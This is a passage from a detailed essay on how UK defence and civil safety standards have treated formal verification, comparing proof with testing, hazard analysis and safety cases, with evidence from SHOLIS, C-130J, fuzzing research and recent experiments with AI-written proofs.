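Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, traces the standard to work inside the ministry in the early 1980s, when the ministry's laboratory was also developing VIPER. In April 1989, a member of Parliament asked why the ministry was writing its own standard when an international one was on the way (Hansard, 1989). Tim Sainsbury, a defence minister, replied that the ministry preferred international standards, but that no adequate one existed for safety-related software in defence equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had started work on its standard after the ministry did. Another member asked whether formal methods would be mandatory, and Sainsbury answered that consultation would settle how far they would be (Hansard, 1989).

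The ministry released the draft later that year. Tierney calls the release controversial and says people in British safety-critical software used 00-55 to air their fears and hopes, largely about the role it gave to formal methods. The draft also banned some programming practices, and one group at a US government workshop in January 1991 was asked to work out how best to handle these bans. Wallace, Kuhn and Cherniavsky (1991), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on High Integrity Software*, report that participants also wanted someone to try out a draft standard on a real project, to see whether developers could meet it at a reasonable cost.

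The ministry issued 00-55 as an interim standard on 5 April 1991. Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, lists its main demands:

- a formal specification of the system's behaviour;
- formal proof, about both the specification and the code;
- verification and validation by a fully independent team;
- static analysis of information flow, timing and memory use;
- formalised systems for managing safety and quality.

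Because full proofs would take a lot of skilled people's time, the standard also provided for a "rigorous argument", which gives the main steps of a proof without the details. It did not treat the two as equivalent. Developers also had to test the software.

Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalls the standard's launch at Malvern, where industry representatives queued up to say that it "wouldn't work, couldn't be made to work and shouldn't even be tried". They had no other suggestions for improving software. Amey attributes this resistance to what he calls the guru effect. A manager who hears of a new method asks the company's best programmers about it, who owe their status to mastering the old one.

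Amey worked for Praxis, which sold the kind of development the standard required. The critics had better reasons than vanity for objecting. ERCIM News (1998) describes a vicious circle in which industry saw formal methods as unproven because the tools were missing, and nobody developed the tools because so few people used the methods. Even the standard's requirements for ordinary testing were hard to meet. In *Testing*, Ould (1991), also from Praxis, compared them with what was then possible and challenged toolmakers to close the gap.

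### How far developers complied

Developers first tried to meet all of the interim standard's requirements about five years after it was issued, with SHOLIS, a system that advises ships' crews on helicopter operations. Praxis built it in 1996 and 1997. There seems to be no count of how many other projects complied or obtained exemptions.

One reason is that a defence standard binds a supplier only through a contract. Sainsbury had left open how widely the ministry would apply 00-55 in its contracts, and military projects last so long that many running in the 1990s must have started under older terms.

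A requirement could also lead to compliance in name only. Chapman describes an unnamed project to build a control system at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level. The developers chose SPARK to satisfy the regulations, but they wrote and tested the code first, planning to convert it to SPARK afterwards. Their code generator put all the program's data at one global level, which SPARK's design rules discourage, and produced code that broke other SPARK rules. The engineers had to change the code late in the project and resented the changes as distortions of their design. Progress slowed, the integrated system failed to meet its requirements, and the team had to reconsider what it was trying to build. The late conversion was probably not the only cause, but engineers who apply a method afterwards to satisfy a rule miss the early warnings that make the method worthwhile.

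### From required methods to a justified argument

On 1 August 1997, the Ministry of Defence replaced the interim standard with *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). The new standard covered all safety-related software, whereas the 1991 standard had covered only safety-critical software. It kept formal methods among the required techniques but let developers justify leaving out some requirements for less critical software. Evidence from software development now had to contribute to a safety case for the whole system.

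The larger change came in a companion standard, 00-56, which had dealt with hazard analysis since 1991. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) explains that Issue 3 stopped prescribing specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases containing explicit arguments and compelling evidence. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, a few months after Issue 3 came out.

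Hamilton gives flexibility as the main advantage, especially for systems with commercial off-the-shelf components. These components rarely come with a formal specification, and suppliers may not release the source code. Writing a specification for someone else's finished software had already proved expensive at Sizewell B. Squair (2005) raised a more basic doubt in *Issues in the Application of Software Safety Standards*, questioning whether standards that prescribe a development process address the real causes of software-related accidents.

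Under the new approach a developer could still use proof, but had to explain what it contributed. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software in the Context of DS*, set out four things that a software safety argument must show. For the tank controller, they would be:

- the requirements are right, so that closing the valve at 95 really does prevent a spill;
- the software satisfies them;
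- an assessor can trace each requirement back to a hazard and forward to the code;
- the software is free of basic faults such as division by zero, and its developers have kept its versions under control.

A proof is excellent evidence that the software satisfies its requirements and contains no division by zero, but not that the requirements are right.

Menon and colleagues call any gap in the evidence an assurance deficit. A developer may leave a deficit in place if closing it would cost more than the benefit warrants. A contractor who tests the tank controller without proving it correct has a deficit, because the tests cover only some filling histories. The contractor may still be able to argue that a proof would be disproportionately expensive.

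This freedom left project teams unsure what would be enough to show that their software was safe. Menon and colleagues give the example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that several attempts to write guidance for software suppliers had failed, and that people still downloaded the obsolete 00-55 more than almost any other defence standard.

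The ministry therefore brought back the number 00-55 in December 2014 for a standard with very different contents. DE&amp;S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement organisation, lists five objectives, none of which names a technique. Developers must define safety requirements for the software, preserve those requirements as they add detail, demonstrate that the software meets them, deal with other unintended behaviour, and establish confidence in proportion to the risk. They are to meet these objectives mainly through civil standards, such as DO-178 for aircraft software and IEC 61508 for industrial control systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), a later issue of 00-55, keeps this preference.

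| Date | Standard | Treatment of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | 00-55, interim | Required for safety-critical software |
| August 1997 | 00-55, Issue 2 | Still required, with more room for exceptions in less critical software |
| December 2004 | 00-56, Issue 3 | Developers choose their evidence and justify it |
| April 2005 | 00-55 declared obsolete | The requirement ends |
| December 2014 | 00-55, Interim Issue 3 | Five objectives, which developers meet mainly through civil standards |
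| July 2021 | 00-055, current issue | Civil standards preferred, other methods allowed with justification |

Whether a British defence contractor has any reason to prove software correct now depends largely on what the civil standards say about proof.

### "Highly recommended" in IEC 61508 and EN 50128

The IEC work that Sainsbury mentioned became IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Its part on software has tables that rate each technique by safety integrity level. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023, has similar tables. The ratings below come from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2011 edition of EN 50128.

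| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508: formal methods for the requirements | no recommendation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| IEC 61508: formal proof for verification | no recommendation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| EN 50128: formal methods for the requirements | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
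| EN 50128: formal proof for verification | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |

Under IEC 61508, a developer who omits a "highly recommended" technique has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. But the standard lists formal and semi-formal methods as alternatives for writing requirements, and a state diagram counts as semi-formal. EN 50128 gives developers at SIL 3 and 4 an approved combination of verification techniques, made up of several kinds of testing and tracing plus either formal proof, static analysis or an analysis of the effects of software errors. A developer who chooses static analysis complies fully and does not have to explain why there is no proof.

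The tables are also vague about what they recommend. In *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on improving IEC 61508, Ladkin objects that "formal methods" names a whole class of techniques. Suppose a summer intern who is learning the proof assistant PVS uses it to check a design, and the company never checks the intern's work. Ladkin thinks it would be hard to claim that the company had used formal methods, but the standard doesn't settle the question. Even an expert's proof about the design may not apply to the product if someone has changed the design since.

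Ladkin and other software engineers listed 26 tasks for which mature mathematical methods exist, such as proving that the source code fulfils the design or calculating the longest time a program can take to run. An assessor could ask whether the developer had done each one. Ladkin would also require developers to check their requirements for consistency, which would have exposed the conflict between the tank's automatic shut-off and the operator's right to hold the valve open.

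The vagueness weakens the incentive to do thorough work. A developer who does very little can claim to have used formal methods and get the same entry in the table as one who proves the whole controller correct. Even the full proof does not clearly entitle the developer to omit any tests.

### Certification credit for aircraft software

Civil aviation has gone furthest in defining which reviews and tests a proof can replace. DO-178C, published in 2011, sets objectives for airborne software at levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Its supplement DO-333 explains how formal analysis can meet some of the objectives that applicants usually meet by review or testing. The earlier DO-178B also allowed formal methods, but only as an alternative that each applicant had to argue for, as Airbus did successfully.

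The most expensive tests at level A are usually those for modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. They must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a controller closes a valve if the level is high or the operator presses a stop button. Three tests are enough:

| Level high | Button pressed | Valve closes |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes |
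| no | yes | yes |

The first two rows show the effect of the level, and the first and third show the effect of the button. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, and a large program contains thousands of decisions. Chapman adds that engineers often have only one or two realistic copies of the aircraft's computer for running such tests.

Suppose the tank were on an aircraft, and the manufacturer wanted to use a proof instead of some of these tests. Under DO-333 it would first state in its certification plan which objectives the proof was meant to satisfy, and obtain the authority's agreement. It would then have to show several things:

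- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning, and the formal requirements faithfully express the ones in ordinary language.
- The method of analysis is sound, so it never reports that a property holds when it might not.
- Every assumption is written down and justified, including the limit of 2 units of inflow per cycle.
- The result holds for the compiled program. The manufacturer can analyse the machine code directly, or prove the property of the source code and show that the compiler preserves it.
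- The tool is reliable enough for this use. DO-178C sets stricter qualification requirements for a verification tool if its results justify omitting other checks.

The manufacturer also has to replace the information it would have gained from measuring test coverage. Code that no test has run may mean that engineers missed a requirement, or it may serve no purpose. A proof that the level stays below 97 would still succeed if the program contained a forgotten routine that blanked a cockpit display. DO-333 therefore requires the manufacturer to show that the analysis completely covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program has no unintended data flows or code without a purpose.

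Even with a proof, the manufacturer has to test the software on the real computer, because a proof about the program can't show that the program and the hardware work together.

### Why applicants keep to the familiar route

The manufacturer must still pay for test equipment and test engineers to run the remaining tests. It also earns credit for each objective separately, so any requirement it can't express formally still needs ordinary tests. Its staff and the certifier both know what a satisfactory set of tests looks like. If the certifier rejects an unfamiliar argument late in the project, the manufacturer must run the tests it skipped, which delays the aircraft.

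Customers can be wary too. Amey describes sales conversations that went well until he suggested a formal model. The aghast client then asked whether they could instead use UML, a popular diagram notation without a precise meaning. He also knew of an organisation that had written a specification in Z and found that most of the suppliers it approached wanted extra money to work from it.

Companies can also save on testing without claiming any credit for proof. Lockheed wrote most of the mission computer software for its C-130J transport aircraft in SPARK and certified it under DO-178B at level A. Chapman reports that Lockheed saved 80% of its expected budget for MC/DC testing. It did all the required tests, but the code had less than a tenth of the usual number of faults when testing began, so the engineers had much less to correct and retest. By then they had used only SPARK's basic analysis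 of data flow. The proofs came later, in Britain, where the Royal Air Force had asked for additional verification.

Chapman acknowledges that SPARK was not the only reason for the saving. Lockheed also had mature procedures and precise requirements, from which it could generate test cases automatically. But the case shows why a sensible manager might not go on to use proof. The simplest analysis had already brought a large saving, and the certifier had nothing unfamiliar to assess.

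### Were the tools unready, or the regulators too lenient?

Some conclude from this history that the ministry required formal methods before the tools and people were ready. Others think that companies will not adopt proof until a regulator requires it.

The record of the 1990s supports the first view, with a qualification. Chapman says SHOLIS disproved the common beliefs that proof needed people with doctorates and that no adequate tools existed. About eight engineers did the work, sharing a single server. But Praxis had trained its own staff for years and owned the SPARK tools. Its success shows that a specialist company could meet the standard, but is little evidence of whether the hundreds of ordinary suppliers the ministry bought from could do the same.

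Chapman estimated that computers had become about a hundred times more powerful within a few years of SHOLIS, so that an engineer could rerun all its proofs overnight. The ministry dropped the proof requirement after these improvements, so unready tools were probably not the only reason. It also wanted to buy more ready-made components by then, which made a standard designed for purpose-built software inconvenient for the ministry as well as for its suppliers.

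Insisting on formal verification clearly can work on a single project. The nuclear inspectorate insisted on it at Sizewell B and got it, at least partially. The defence ministry insisted on it for 14 years, but proof did not become normal practice. The second view can explain this only if the ministry did not insist very hard. That is plausible, given how much depended on individual contracts, but nobody has shown it.

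The two views could both be right at different times, as the invented figures from the previous section suggest. When people wrote the proofs, the contractor lost money even if the proof replaced every test it could, so no rule about credit could have made up the loss. A regulator had to either require proof or leave the contractor alone. When AI writes the proofs, the contractor breaks even if it saves £0.3 million on testing, including the costs of qualifying the tool and persuading the certifier. Whether proof is worthwhile for the contractor now depends on whether the regulator grants credit for it and how much work that credit takes to claim.

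### AI-written proofs under these rules

The editions described here date from 2023 or earlier, before AI could write proofs of whole programs. Their general rules still apply to such proofs, and some of the rules favour their use. DO-178C requires an applicant to qualify a tool only if the applicant relies on its output without checking it. If a proof checker verifies every step, the applicant would have to qualify the checker but probably not the language model that wrote the proof. Proofs about machine code, like those for Signal and the open-source libraries, also remove the need to show that what was proved about the source code still holds after compilation.

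Other requirements are as demanding as before. Somebody must still show that the formal requirements express what the ordinary ones mean, and that the processor model matches the aircraft's computer despite simplifications such as assuming a single thread. Under the 2021 issue of 00-055, a contractor who departs from recognised good practice must propose the alternative and justify it. Standard 00-56 has also required a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A proof of 600,000 lines is not comprehensible, so the contractor would need a short, readable argument explaining the theorem and why its assumptions hold, with the proof as supporting evidence.

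Cheaper proofs could also change what a goal-based standard requires, without any change to its text. Suppose a proof would lower the chance of a £200 million accident by half a percentage point, a benefit worth £1 million. If people write the proof and verification costs £2.5 million, as in the invented example, a contractor can reasonably argue that this is too much and leave the assurance deficit in place. If AI cuts the cost to £0.7 million, that argument fails, and an assessor applying the guidance that Menon and colleagues describe would be entitled to ask why there is no proof.

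## How verification compares with testing, hazard analysis and safety cases

A contractor without a formal proof will usually tell the assessor that other evidence covers the same risk. This is true for some kinds of failure but not others, because engineers use each method to look for different problems.

### What each method can find

Most of the methods in this comparison appeared in the first section, but system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, did not. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it as a hazard analysis based on control loops. In a control loop, a person or a device gives commands, equipment carries them out, and measurements come back. The analyst works in four steps:

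- name the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that lead to them, such as a level above the tank's rim;
- draw the control loops, including the people in them;
- for each command, decide when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long;
- work out why a person or device might do this anyway.

The tank's controller, valve and gauge form one loop. An operator who can hold the valve open forms a second, and the staff who set the flow in the pipeline form a third. A missing or late command to close the valve is dangerous. Closing the valve too abruptly may also be dangerous, because it can send a pressure surge up the pipeline. In the last step, the analyst often finds that a controller has incorrect information about the state of the plant. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck, so everyone was wrong about the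 level, and the supervisors didn't know that the flow had risen.

The table describes what engineers can use each method for. It doesn't rate how well the methods work in practice, which hardly anyone has measured.

| Method | Coding error | Wrong requirement | Component failure | Operator error | Unforeseen interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Rules it out, within the model | Finds contradictions and missing cases | Only if the model includes it | Only if the model includes it | Only between parts in the model |
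| Testing | Finds some | Finds some, late | Finds some, if testers cause failures | Finds some, in trials with operators | Finds some, if the parts run together |
| Failure modes analysis and fault trees | No | Rarely | Main purpose | As an event with a probability | Rarely |
| HAZOP | No | Finds some | Yes | Yes | Finds some |
| STPA | No | Main purpose | Yes | Yes | Main purpose |
| Safety case | Shows where evidence is missing | Same | Same | Same | Same |

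A typical coding error is writing "above 95" where the design has "95 or above". An attempt to prove the code correct fails at exactly 95, but a tester notices the error only if a test uses that value. In a hazard analysis, "the controller doesn't send the close command" is a single event, whatever its cause. The analysis may lead engineers to add a second shut-off, which limits the damage from the error, but it won't show them the mistake in the code.

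The threshold of 95 is the wrong requirement if the valve takes two cycles to close and the gauge can be off by one unit. Engineers could still prove that the controller meets that requirement, but they could not prove that the tank never overflows if their model included the slow valve and the inaccurate gauge. Testers can find the problem when they try the real valve, but by then it is expensive to correct. A HAZOP team may find it by discussing "more level", and an STPA analyst by asking how late the close command can safely be. Failure modes analysis and fault trees usually take the intended design as given.

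Failure modes analysis is the natural way to find the consequences of a stuck gauge. HAZOP and STPA teams start from a problem, such as a high level or incorrect information about the level, and identify the stuck gauge as a possible cause. Testers can disconnect a gauge and watch what happens. A proof can also cover gauge failures, for example by showing that the level stays below 100 as long as at least one of two gauges is right, but it covers only the failures that the specifier thought of.

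A formal model can include the button that holds the valve open, but not the reasons a tired operator would keep pressing it for too long. A fault tree assigns that mistake a probability, such as PSLG's 0.01. HAZOP and STPA teams ask what the operator could see and believe at the time, and trials with real operators may show that the teams' answers are wrong.

Dangerous interactions between components are hard to find with any method. Suppose another tank on the pipeline fills up and closes its valve, which pushes more petrol into ours. Every component has worked as designed. A proof or test of one tank can't reveal this danger, and a fault tree includes it only if somebody already knew of it. The STPA diagram shows two controllers acting on the same flow, which gives the analyst a reason to look. But no analyst can know that the list of dangers is complete. Barroca and McDermid say this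 is why people generally accept that nobody can fully demonstrate that a specification is adequate.

Engineers writing a safety case have to connect each claim to evidence. The safety case doesn't find faults by itself, but this work may lead them to notice, for example, that nobody has measured how fast a valve closes.

### How much testing a failure rate needs

The strongest general argument for proof over testing concerns very low failure rates. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−λt). To show with confidence 1 − α that the rate is below λ, engineers must test for so long that a system with rate λ would survive with a probability of only α. Setting e^(−λt) = α gives

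t = −ln(α)/λ

Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 99% confidence takes t = 4.6/10⁻⁹ = 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, of testing without a failure. Butler and Johnson's figure of 114,000 years is for a billion hours of testing, which would give only 63% confidence. Testing a thousand copies at once reduces 525,000 years to 525. If one failure occurs, the required time rises to 6.6 billion hours. If the engineers then correct the fault, they have a different program and, strictly speaking, should start the test again.

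The same reasoning applies to equipment that works on demand. A shut-off that fails on one demand in ten has a probability of 0.9ⁿ of passing n tests in a row, which falls below 1% at n = 44.

| Requirement | Testing without failure for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands (the minimum for SIL 1) | 44 demands |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands (the minimum for SIL 3) | 4,603 demands |
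| Fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 hours (SIL 1, continuous use) | 460,000 hours, or 53 years |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years |

The argument is overwhelming for an airliner's flight controls but weak for an ordinary overfill shut-off, which a site can test with 44 demands in a few weeks. Those demands have to be realistic, and the tests reveal little about whether a valve will seize up after five idle years. Even so, an engineer working at SIL 1 can reasonably feel that testing is enough, which is probably one reason proof is rare outside the most critical systems.

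Two papers published in 1993 made the argument about very low failure rates well known. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software by statistical testing. They added that running several separately written versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which is just as hard to measure. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that a good record proves little. If we start with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

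Neither result shows that a proof can establish the failure rate that testing can't. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that the specification contains no dangerous mistake, and suppose such a mistake would cause a failure every 10,000 hours. Even if the proof is perfect, the expected failure rate is 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target. Nobody knows how to make engineers' doubt about a specification a hundred times smaller than that. Both results show that critical software needs some evidence besides testing, and proof is one candidate, along with simple design, careful review and independent back-up.

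Barroca and McDermid accept this. They observe that authorities use subjective judgment to decide whether critical systems may enter service, whatever the calculations. They argue that confidence should come from understanding a system and from reaching the same conclusion in several independent ways, and a proof is one of those ways. They also warn against treating reliability as safety. Software that hardly ever fails can still be unsafe if a single failure is catastrophic. Conversely, reports indicated that the software that shuts down French nuclear reactors had shown five anomalies, none of which led to a safety incident.

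Johnson and Butler conclude in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design a system so that it can be analysed. Formal verification is manageable only if the design suits it, and a reliability calculation is manageable only if the design has few components and they interact simply. For the tank, a separate switch wired directly to a valve may be easier to justify than a complex controller with a long proof.

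### What SHOLIS measured

The best direct comparison comes from SHOLIS, the naval helicopter system that Praxis built under the 1991 defence standard. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, records 330 faults and 19 person-years of work. It counts as faults only mistakes that could have led to a fault in the delivered system. The last column is calculated from the percentages for each phase in *Fault Breakdown*.

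| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 111 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 39 |
| Integration tests | 1.25% | 1% | 22 |
| Proof about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 20 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.25% | 1.5% | 14 |
| Unit tests | 15.75% | 25% | 11 |

The remaining faults turned up during specification, design, coding and other work. Integration and acceptance tests each found only about four faults, too few to give reliable rates. The comparison between unit testing and specification proof is much more reliable, because each found slightly over 50 faults. Unit testing took ten times the effort of specification proof.

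Specification proof had the advantage of coming first, when there were the most faults to find. King and colleagues report a comparison that partly corrects for this. While two engineers worked on the proofs, an independent team read the same specification to write about 300 pages of system tests, which took a similar amount of effort. The proofs exposed 50 faults in the specification, and the test writers noticed four. Both teams had reviewed the specification beforehand.

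The main advantage of the person writing the proof was probably having to understand every line. Of the 32 faults that King and colleagues sorted by type, 11 were operations that contradicted themselves or an invariant, 7 were missing cases, and 4 came from failing to record what the user had done earlier. In the other 10, the condition being proved was correct, but the prover noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour or left a value undefined. The proofs were mostly arguments on paper, with some help from a tool, and no machine checked the steps, so the most productive phase of SHOLIS was not formal verification in the strict sense.

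The calculation leaves out the effort of writing the specification in the notation Z, because Praxis would have written it anyway. A company that normally writes its specifications in English would have to count it. Specification took another 5% of the effort, and adding all of that to the effort spent on the proofs reduces their yield to about 37 faults per person-year, roughly the same as system validation. This figure understates the proofs' yield, because programmers and testers also used the specification, but it is a better guide for a newcomer than 111.

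Software tools did check the code proofs. They generated about 9,000 conditions and proved 6,800 automatically, and engineers used an interactive prover for most of the rest. Most of the faults were subtle, such as an overflow in very unlikely circumstances. One was serious because a route through the program broke an invariant on which the safety argument relied. Once the developer understood this fault, pressing a few buttons put the real system into an invalid state.

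Most of the unit testing came before the code proof, so the tests had already removed many of the easier faults. King and colleagues checked a sample of the unit-testing faults and confirmed that the proofs would have caught them too. However, the tests found faults in two small but critical calculations where the proof tools couldn't reason about rounding. Acceptance testing revealed problems that no proof could have found. Amey mentions a requirement, impossible to express in Z, that the system keep working while somebody removes and replaces its circuit boards.

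King and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how severe the faults were. Three of the four worked for Praxis, which sold this kind of development, and they studied only one project. The system was also unusually suitable because it ran as a single process on one processor, and they doubted they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. In the mailing-list discussion *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, Ladkin (2016) pointed out that SHOLIS was already old and that formal techniques had improved since. Unit testing has improved too, so the exact rates are obsolete. The finding most likely to hold up is the 50 faults against four, because both groups studied the same document at the same time.

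### Other comparisons with numbers

Praxis delivered CDIS, an air traffic display system, in 1992. Amey reports about 0.75 faults per thousand lines of delivered code, close to a tenth of the rate in comparable systems, with productivity at least as good. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) examined the project independently in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*. They begin by warning that people tend to think of evaluation only after using a new method, which makes careful measurement difficult if not impossible.

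King and colleagues cite their study as evidence that a formal specification leads to simpler, more understandable code. *Comments on Formal Methods Application* calls the results inconclusive and says rigorous evaluation of formal methods is scarce. The two views are compatible. Simpler code is a plausible benefit, but a study of one finished project can't separate the method's effect from that of the people who used it. Praxis had experienced staff, and the systems in Amey's comparison had different developers and customers. CDIS also involved very little proof, so its low fault rate is evidence for formal specification rather than proof.

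One incident on the C-130J aircraft suggests how much less work static analysis can take than testing to find one kind of fault. Chapman reports that engineers spent 30 person-days, and some nights, on a test rig without finding a simple error in how a function used its data. The SPARK tool's basic analysis led them to it in about one person-hour. Chapman worked for the company that made the tool and chose a striking example. The analysis was also much simpler than a proof of correctness.

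*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* reports a more rigorous comparison of testing and review. Professional programmers found more faults by reading code than by either of two kinds of testing, but advanced students did not do so consistently, and the results depended on the type of software. The figures from SHOLIS may also depend on the people and the program, so they can't be expected to hold everywhere.

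### Donaldson's move to fuzzing

After several years of looking for data races with GPUVerify, Donaldson turned to testing the compilers for graphics processors. He recruited an undergraduate, Christopher Lidbury, to adapt Csmith, a random tester for C compilers, to OpenCL, a language for programming these processors. The resulting tool, CLsmith, found more than 50 compiler bugs, most of them in commercial products. It raised no false alarms, and the developers fixed the bugs it found.

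Graphics compilers were harder to test because there was no single correct output to check against. The language for shaders, the programs that draw images, deliberately leaves the precision of arithmetic loose, so two correct compilers can produce slightly different pictures. Donaldson's team built a tool, GraphicsFuzz, that did not need a correct picture. It took a shader and made random changes that should not affect the image, such as adding code that never runs. It then drew the original and the changed version on the same device. If the pictures clearly differed, the compiler had a bug.

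The same method would work on the tank controller. An engineer may not know when the valve should close for each of a million random filling histories, but raising every reading in a history by one unit should never make the controller close the valve later. Such a rule is a partial specification, and Donaldson sees it as a link between fuzzing and formal methods.

| Tool | What it checked | What it found | Effort | Guarantee |
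|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUVerify | Programs for graphics processors | Several data races | A team of students, researchers and Microsoft collaborators, over several years | No data races, when the proof succeeds |
| CLsmith | OpenCL compilers | More than 50 bugs | A tool built by one undergraduate | None |
| GraphicsFuzz | Shader compilers | Bugs with every graphics processor and driver tested | A research team, later a company that Google bought | None |

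GraphicsFuzz found bugs through which a malicious web page could capture the contents of other browser tabs on one Samsung phone, and another page could crash a Windows 10 computer when somebody visited it. Google later used the technique to add hundreds of tests to the suite that Vulkan graphics drivers have to pass, so that manufacturers would not repeat the mistakes.

The three tools checked different software, and Donaldson gives no figures for the hours spent, so his experience is not an equal comparison of proof and fuzzing. He also notes that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how unreliable the software is as on how good the fuzzer is. Shader compilers had plenty of bugs, and their loose specification left little to prove them against. His experience does explain why a capable researcher would leave formal methods. Fuzzing gave him confirmed bugs in programs of millions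 of lines, while GPUVerify gave him a guarantee that sometimes depended on an unpredictable solver.

A safety engineer needs to know more than how many bugs a method has found. Fuzzers detect crashes easily, but *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) states that fuzzers struggle with logic bugs in mature code, because such bugs may produce nothing distinctive while the program runs. For example, a controller might leave the valve open without crashing. The engineer can add a check that stops the simulation whenever the level reaches 97. This check uses the same property as the proof, so a team that writes a formal specification gets better tests from it even if it never proves anything.

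Proof and fuzzing can also each catch bugs that the other misses. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the zlib compression library revealed a buffer overflow. The bug was in the supporting code that Lean supplies to run the program, which the proof assumed was correct.

### When AI agents choose the method

AI has made both testing and proof cheaper. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, a programmer describes using OpenAI's Codex to write a fuzzer in January 2026. In a few weeks, the programmer found and fixed five bugs in one part of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. The fuzzer then took longer to find anything, and the programmer lost interest. A manager who compares the cost of AI-assisted proof with last year's cost of testing will therefore overstate the saving from proof.

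In September 2026, Luu compared methods more systematically in *agentic testing*. Luu had AI agents write software for the Zstd compression format under different instructions, most of which named a testing technique or a formal tool. Luu ran each instruction 80 times at each of two effort levels, using GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted how many programs passed every test in a hidden set.

The formal tools did not help. At the higher effort level, fuzzing and similar techniques did slightly better on average than formal methods, and agents with no special instructions did well above average. The agents mostly proved things that were irrelevant to the likely bugs. In one "proof", they assumed that three numbers lay within certain limits and then concluded the same thing. Their tests were often no better. Several agents read a stream of bits in the wrong order and didn't notice, because their test data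 were the same forwards and backwards.

Luu, who had never used some of the tools, warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking, and stronger models have appeared since. The experiment mainly measured how well agents choose what to prove. In the no-crash project, people had chosen the property before Claude began, and the proofs were useful. A safety team that tells an agent only to "use formal verification" may get a program with a machine-checked proof of an unimportant property.

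### Why hazard analysis spread without better evidence

Companies commonly use hazard analysis without measured evidence that it works, so a lack of such evidence cannot by itself explain why formal verification is rare. In *System Safety Practice*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) searched for published studies of how effectively current methods prevent software and control systems from contributing to hazards, and found none. They quote the safety researchers McDermid and Rae, who asked, "How did systems get so safe despite inadequate and inadequately applied techniques?"

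Their own survey, which ran from July to September 2017, drew answers from 124 safety practitioners, mainly through online groups and mailing lists. Respondents could name several methods they knew:

| Method | Respondents familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Failure modes analysis | 90 |
| Fault trees | 78 |
| HAZOP | 59 |
| STPA and related methods | 16 |
| Safety cases and other assurance cases | 5 |

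The figure for safety cases is surprisingly low. Gleirscher and Nyokabi revised some of their categories using answers typed under "other", so safety cases may not have been on the list respondents saw. Even so, the survey provides no evidence that safety cases have spread as widely as failure modes analysis. They are common where an authority asks for them, as the British defence ministry does.

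Of the 58 respondents who rated formal methods, 69% expected them to have a medium or high positive effect on safety. Many others probably had no opinion, since so few answered. When asked about existing techniques such as failure modes analysis and fault trees, 49% of respondents agreed that these had become too difficult to apply to complex modern systems, and 32% disagreed.

Part of the explanation is that hazard analysis has no substitute. A project has to decide what could go wrong before it can write safety requirements, so it can't skip this work even if the method is imperfect. Formal verification, by contrast, is mostly an alternative to tests that the project already knows how to run.

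Hazard analysis is also easier to start. A process engineer can contribute to a HAZOP on the first day, under an experienced leader, because the discussion is in ordinary language. King and colleagues thought that the specification proofs on SHOLIS needed significant experience of Z and some experience of proof. Code proof was more accessible, since only one of the engineers had used the tools before, although all of them had worked with formal methods for several years. AI now supplies much of this skill, but judging the result still takes an engineer who can read the theorem.

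Hazard analysis and safety cases can also use documents that the project needs anyway. A HAZOP team works from the pipe drawings, failure modes analysis starts from the parts list, and a safety case can use existing test reports and analyses. A proof usually needs a new specification in a new notation. Hazard analysis is also useful when it is only half done, because each row of the worksheet may lead to an improvement. An unfinished proof may have exposed errors, but it provides no theorem to show an assessor.

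Regulators and assessors reinforce these habits because they expect a hazard analysis and know what a normal one looks like, whereas most civil standards allow a proof but do not require one. Precedent also matters inside companies. Gleirscher and Nyokabi's respondents considered expert opinion, experience from similar projects and reports of past accidents the most valuable sources for safety decisions. An engineer who consults the previous project will find a failure modes analysis to copy, but probably not a proof.

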